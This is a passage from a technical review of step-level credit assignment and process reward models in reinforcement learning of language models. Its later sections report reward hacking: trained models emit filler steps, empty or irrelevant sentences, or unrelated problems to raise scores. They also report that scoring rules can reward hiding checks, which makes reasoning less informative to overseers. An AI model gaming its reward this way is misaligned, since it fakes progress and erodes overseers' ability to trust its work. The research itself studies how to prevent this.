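If the judge marks steps 2, 3 and 4 of the failed coat chain as invalid and A = −0.77, those steps receive −1.71, −1.40 and −1.15. The other three steps, including the sound first step and the useful check at the end, receive +0.77 each. The false premise in step 2 gets the most blame. However, a step's penalty depends on its position, not on how much harm it did. If the first error came at the last step, its penalty would be only 0.77.

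MRPO beat GRPO on all four models tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, but only by 0.4 to 1.1 points on average across eight benchmarks. The comparison used one training run per method. The GRPO baseline also received the judge's step scores, averaged into the reward for the whole answer. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of assigning those scores to particular steps, not the full benefit of having them.

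The effect on the reasoning was larger. The share of answers whose first invalid step came in roughly the first 40% of the chain fell from 58.6% before training to 21.6% with GRPO and 13.4% with MRPO. These figures also come from using GPT-5-mini as the judge. With two other judge models, the ordering was the same but the differences were smaller.

Jung and colleagues also tried other penalties. The table shows average accuracy for some of them.

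| Training | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.1% | 28.7% |
| Same penalty at every position | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Penalty falls linearly to zero | 25.2% | 27.7% |
| Exponential penalty (MRPO) | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Exponential scheme, applied to right answers too | 25.6% | 27.3% |

Every alternative did worse than GRPO, so step-level credit helped in only one form. It is unclear whether the exponential shape is the reason it helped. MRPO multiplies the penalty for an invalid step by between 1 and 2.7, while the linear version multiplies it by between 0 and 1, so the two differ in the overall size of the penalty as well as its shape.

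Other methods don't use a judge. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, give more of the GRPO advantage to tokens with more influence on the final answer. They measure influence either by altering tokens or, with much less computation, from gradients. They report that both versions clearly beat GRPO. But a token's influence doesn't show whether it is at fault. In the coat problem, the correct division by 0.9 may affect the final answer as much as the false premise does.

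### What happens to errors that the model repairs?

Outcome reward also assigns credit badly when the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. Suppose the model writes 0.9P, flags the mismatch at step 6, replaces 0.9P with 0.88P at step 7 and gives the right answer at step 8. The table compares the GRPO advantage from the earlier group of eight with the change in value at each step, using invented but plausible numbers.

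| Step | GRPO | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (names the price P) | +1.29 | 0 |
| 2 (false premise) | +1.29 | −0.325 |
| 3 to 6 (calculation and check) | +1.29 each | 0 |
| 7 (correction) | +1.29 | +0.90 |
| 8 (answer of $200) | +1.29 | +0.05 |

GRPO makes both the false premise and its correction more likely. Fan and colleagues show a similar case from ALFWorld. In a successful attempt, GRPO gave three fruitless searches the same credit as the steps that found, cleaned and delivered a potato, while the judge scored the searches differently from those steps.

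As with GRPO's other misplaced credit, this partly averages out over many chains. Suppose the model writes the false premise with probability q, and its value is v₁ after the false premise and v₂ after the correct one. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average credit for the false premise is

−(1 − q)(v₂ − v₁)

If q is 0.4, v₂ is 0.9 and v₁ is 0.1, the average credit is −0.48, so training strongly discourages the premise even though it sometimes appears in successful chains. If the model gets better at repairing the error and v₁ rises to 0.85, the average credit is only −0.03, so training does little to discourage the premise.

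More precise value estimates would not change this, because the formula also gives the true advantage of the false premise. Only a scorer that judges whether each step is correct would keep penalizing an error that the model reliably repairs.

Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose of training. If only the final answer matters, a model that often errs but nearly always recovers is almost as good as one that doesn't err. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to re-examine and revise its reasoning without step rewards. Penalizing every false step might discourage useful guesses, and Setlur and colleagues note that a model may need to write trivial or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. MRPO did poorly when it also adjusted the steps of right answers, which is consistent with this.

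Relying on a model to repair its own errors is riskier when actions can't be undone or when answers must be short, because corrections take space. An agent that buys the wrong product on WebShop can't correct the mistake. Relying on repairs is also a poor fit for uses such as teaching, where people read the reasoning as well as the answer.

### How large are the gains?

The table brings together the main training comparisons, including those from earlier sections. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy or success.

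| Method | Source of credit | Model trained | Gain over baseline | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-scored expert iteration (Uesato and colleagues) | Scorer trained on human step labels | 70B model | 0.6 to 2.6 points | Human labels for 1,560 solutions |
| PAV | Change in another model's success rate | Gemma 2 | Over 6% | Continuations to train the verifier |
| VinePPO | Continuations from every step | RhoMath 1.1B, DeepSeekMath 7B | Reached PPO's best accuracy 1.5 to 3 times faster | 1.9 to 4.8 times as long per training step |
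| TDRM | PRM score added to the reward for the answer | Eight models | 0.1 to 6.5 points | A PRM trained on step labels |
| TPPO | Critic that adds up evidence | Qwen3 4B and 8B | 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO | No labels or continuations beyond PPO's |
| SRPO | Resets to the step the model blames | Qwen2.5 14B, OLMo-3 7B | Best score in 13 of 20 comparisons | About 1.5 times the training time |
| InT | Replacement for the faulty step | Qwen3 4B | 2.9 points | Reference solutions and extra fine-tuning |
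| MRPO | Judge's verdict and position of the step | Four models, 7B to 8B | 0.4 to 1.1 points | About 12% more than GRPO with the same judge |
| DM-PRM | Judge's estimate of progress | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 23.7 points on ALFWorld, 13.1 on WebShop | Under $20 per ALFWorld run |

The baselines use final-answer rewards or outcome reward models, except MRPO's, which also includes step scores. TDRM rewards whole answers, so its gains are not evidence for step-level credit in the strict sense.

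The table can't show which method is best. Zhang rejects any ranking across papers because the papers use different models, data, graders and numbers of attempts. Nearly all these results also come from researchers testing their own method, and methods that failed to beat the baseline are less likely to be published.

Few of these experiments show how much results vary between training runs. In a detailed check of 42 papers, Zhang found repeated training runs in only one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents. The lack of repeated runs matters little for a gain of 24 points, but a gain of one point from a single run could easily be chance.

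Unequal compute is harder to correct for. A method that samples continuations, consults a judge or trains a verifier should be compared with a GRPO baseline that uses the same amount of compute on extra attempts. Comparing accuracy after equal numbers of training steps doesn't account for this difference. According to Zhang, no paper has systematically tested whether a fixed amount of compute is better used on many attempts with crude credit or fewer with precise credit. Zhang expects precise credit to help more as tasks get longer, since uniform credit already works for short ones.

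The models in the table are small, except for the one Uesato and colleagues trained in 2022, so it is uncertain how the gains would change with size. A stronger model is less likely to fail every attempt at a problem and corrects more of its own errors, which should make outcome reward more effective. But stronger models also take on longer tasks, where a single final reward gives less information about each step. The companies with the strongest models publish few details of how they train them, so the success of those models is not evidence for either kind of credit.

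## What goes wrong when a model is trained to please a step scorer?

DeepSeek is one of the few companies to have explained why it trained a strong reasoning model without step scores. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for setting aside process reward models (PRMs). First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are difficult to collect at scale. Third, a model inevitably learns to exploit a PRM during training, and retraining the PRM takes more compute and complicates the process. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers but not worth the extra compute in large-scale training. It adds that its failure with PRMs doesn't prove they can't work.

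This kind of exploitation, in which the score rises but the model gets no better at the task, is called *reward hacking*. DeepSeek also encountered it outside reasoning tasks. In the last stage of R1's training, the company used a reward model of human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Later work has eased the first two problems. Models can mark the boundaries of their own thoughts, as in SRPO, and the best step judges now score far higher on ProcessBench than the PRMs of 2024. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Exploitation has been harder to prevent, and it depends partly on how training combines the step scores.

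### Why summing scores rewards filler

Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up, so a step's credit is its own score plus all the later ones. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this summing is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, counts only the worst score in the chain. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that score as its credit, and later steps get 0.

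Suppose a PRM scores each step of the failed coat chain only on whether it follows from the preceding text, giving −1 to the false premise and 0.5 to every other step. The table shows the credit before a baseline is subtracted during training.

| Step | Score | Credit, summed | Credit, worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 (false premise) | −1 | 1.0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
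| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6 (failure surfaces) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With summed scores, the false premise gets positive credit because four valid steps follow it. The whole chain totals 1.5, the same as a correct three-step solution. As with Q-function rewards, restating the question four times would let the failed chain beat the correct one, here by raising its total to 3.5. PURE uses the minimum step score, which an extra step can never raise. The failed chain therefore scores −1 with or without this filler, below the correct solution's 0.5.

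PURE also gives −1 to the sound first step, so it does not single out the flawed premise. It is also sensitive to false alarms. If a PRM wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, a flawless 50-step chain has a 64% chance of having at least one step flagged, which then sets the score for the whole chain.

### PURE in training

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math 7B.

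| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| PRM, summed scores | About 30% after 80 training steps |
| Verified final answers | 48.3% |
| PRM, worst score | 48.3% |
| PRM, worst score, plus verified answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

(The paper gives 49.3% for the worst score alone, but the five results it lists average 48.3%.)

Training on summed scores collapsed at training step 25, even with some verified answers included. The cause is visible in one answer from training, where the first three steps planned the solution and the other six tried to carry it out. Summing gave the planning steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and gave every solution step a negative credit, so the model learned to plan without solving the problem. PURE gave all nine steps negative credit, with the largest penalty at the first incorrect one.

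PURE's PRM-based training reached the same accuracy on MATH500 as training on verified answers in about 30% as many steps. But with the PRM as the only reward, reward hacking still began around step 270. The PRM's reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply, and the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step without seeing later ones, so its scores could not reflect that no solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The accuracies in the table for PURE come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect the later decline.

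### Other scoring rules have other loopholes

Rahman and colleagues tested several more ways of turning step judgments into rewards. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, with rewards from two published PRMs, using the scoring rule suited to each.

| Reward | What the model learned to write | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Partly the share of steps judged correct | Many tiny steps | Rahman and colleagues |
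| Partly step scores divided by the number of steps | The whole solution as one step | Rahman and colleagues |
| Lowest step score | One empty sentence | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Predicted chance of success at the last step | Elaborate but wrong reasoning | Tiwari and colleagues |

Scoring a solution by its share of correct steps keeps the score from growing with every added step, but filler still reduces the effect of an error. In the coat problem, five sound steps out of six give a share of 0.83, and adding 14 correct filler steps raises it to 0.95. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a problem that took the model 19 steps early in training later took 39, because the model had learned to break simple additions into several parts.

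Writing the whole solution as one step defeats the purpose of step scores, because the PRM can no longer locate the error. Gadetsky and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained a model on their unsupervised PRM, although hacking began much later than with a PRM trained on labels. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the baseline caused the one-step answers. One version subtracted an average score at every step, so answers with more steps lost more. The baseline also caused DM-PRM's problem with purchases on WebShop.

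Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step removes the incentive to add filler, but it also means that every additional step can lower the score. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the model soon answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM gave this sentence a perfect score because it contains no error, while accuracy fell to zero.

With the other PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained model's answers without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's answers had averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. This was a severe test, because the problems came from the AIME competition and were so hard for such a small model that it had little chance of raising its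 score by solving them.

### What if the scorer notices the error too late?

Delayed errors create two further incentives. The argument for them rests on invented scores, and none of these experiments tests it directly.

The table of summed credit shows the first incentive. A PRM that judges each step locally gives a positive score to every valid deduction from a false premise, so the premise receives more credit the longer the model reasons from "0.9P" before anything contradicts it.

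The second problem arises when a PRM penalizes only the step where the error surfaces, not the earlier flawed premise. Suppose it gives −1 to step 6, where the mismatch appears, and 0.5 to every other step. The table compares three ways the chain could go.

| What the model does | Sum of scores | Worst score | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers $195.56 after step 4, without checking | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
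| Checks, finds the mismatch and submits $195.56 anyway | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Checks, finds the mismatch and reaches $200 in two more steps | 2.5 | −1 | 1 |

Under either rule, a model that can't repair the error scores higher if it leaves out the check. The worst-score rule is more harmful because it scores an unchecked wrong answer above a corrected right one. Adding the outcome reward would reverse that order only if its weight were above 1.5. True advantages don't reward leaving out the check, since they add up to the same total for every failed chain, with or without it.

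The model would then make the same mistake but leave less evidence of it. More generally, researchers have found that penalizing what models write in their reasoning can make it less informative to the people overseeing them.

PRMs miss some false premises. Tiwari and colleagues inserted unsupported assumptions into solutions, such as "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20". Scores from the PRM that looks for the first error fell by 0.78 on average, although many altered solutions still scored high. Scores from the PRM that predicts success fell by only 0.15, which isn't necessarily a mistake, since some of the assumptions may have been harmless.

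### Anchoring the scores to the outcome

The best-tested remedy is to combine step scores with verified answers. In PURE, adding verified answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and gave the highest average accuracy for all three models. Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained five points over training with verified answers alone, but most of that gain came from one benchmark, where the model answered nine more of 40 problems correctly. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points.

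Checking final answers doesn't prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the model had begun to produce long, repetitive responses that ended with the correct answer. The answer checker accepted them, and the PRM had not learned to penalize repetition.

Another approach uses the PRM only to remove credit. Rahman and colleagues' *selective advantage* starts with the same GRPO advantage for every step, then sets it to zero for correct steps in failed answers and incorrect steps in successful ones. In the failed coat chain, the false premise would keep its advantage of −0.77 and the other five steps would get 0, which is close to ideal. Across three benchmarks, this method averaged 44.0% and uniform credit averaged 41.1%. But without a penalty on the number of steps, the model again wrote more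 and more of them, and the PRM found few errors in the longer answers.

In these experiments, the PRM's overall verdict decided whether an answer counted as successful. Using this verdict as the only reward, with uniform credit, gave 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from verified answers. A PRM can therefore be useful for training even without its scores for individual steps. But without strict rules on answer format, the model added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM gave it full marks for that problem.

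*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff for agents. An agent that earned a separate reward for each action on a web page kept filling in fields and never submitted the form. Giving those rewards only after success removes this incentive, but it also removes the signal when every attempt fails. The paper proposes relaxing this condition early in training and enforcing it once the agent sometimes succeeds. Progress rewards should also depend on the verified state of the page, not on the agent's actions.

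### Scores that include their own uncertainty

An ordinary PRM gives a single number, whether or not it has good grounds for it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a PRM to predict two: the chance of success μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the prediction is more certain. Together they define a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

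σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

If two steps both score 0.6, but κ is 5 for one and 95 for the other, their standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.05. Training uses the number of successes among 16 continuations from each prefix. If 10 of the 16 succeed, an ordinary PRM is trained as though the true success rate were 0.625, while this method treats the count as a sample that several true rates could have produced.

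When choosing the best of 16 answers to visual math problems, Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty for steps with uncertain scores. This raised average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over an ordinary PRM, depending on the base model. Their PRM detected wrong steps about as well as the ordinary one, so the gain came from choosing better among the answers.

The uncertainty can also help choose where to restart a solution. Li and colleagues' method finds the earliest step whose score is too low after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, then samples new continuations from just before that step. It stops once one answer is clearly ahead. The method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than writing 16 full answers and was slightly more accurate.

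They did not use these scores as a training reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does use uncertainty in GRPO, but it reduces the weight of whole answers rather than steps. In both cases, the uncertainty estimate also comes from a learned model. If the PRM gave "Thank you" a high score with low uncertainty, the estimate would not prevent the hacking that Cheng and colleagues saw.

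### Refreshing the scorer during training

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the model's answers move away from the data the PRM learned from. Cheng and colleagues recommend retraining the PRM alongside the model but did not test this. Retraining would also bring back the resource demands that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

TANGO, a 2025 method by Zha and others, trains the model and its PRM together. In results that Rahman and colleagues collected, it averaged 49.5% on five math benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for training with their own fixed PRM and 45.2% for training with verified answers alone. TANGO's figures come from a separate paper with different training, so the comparison doesn't show whether updating the PRM during training helped.

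Zhang recommends checking a scorer's judgments against sampled continuations or direct changes to a step. Repeating that check during training could show when a PRM's scores stop predicting success.
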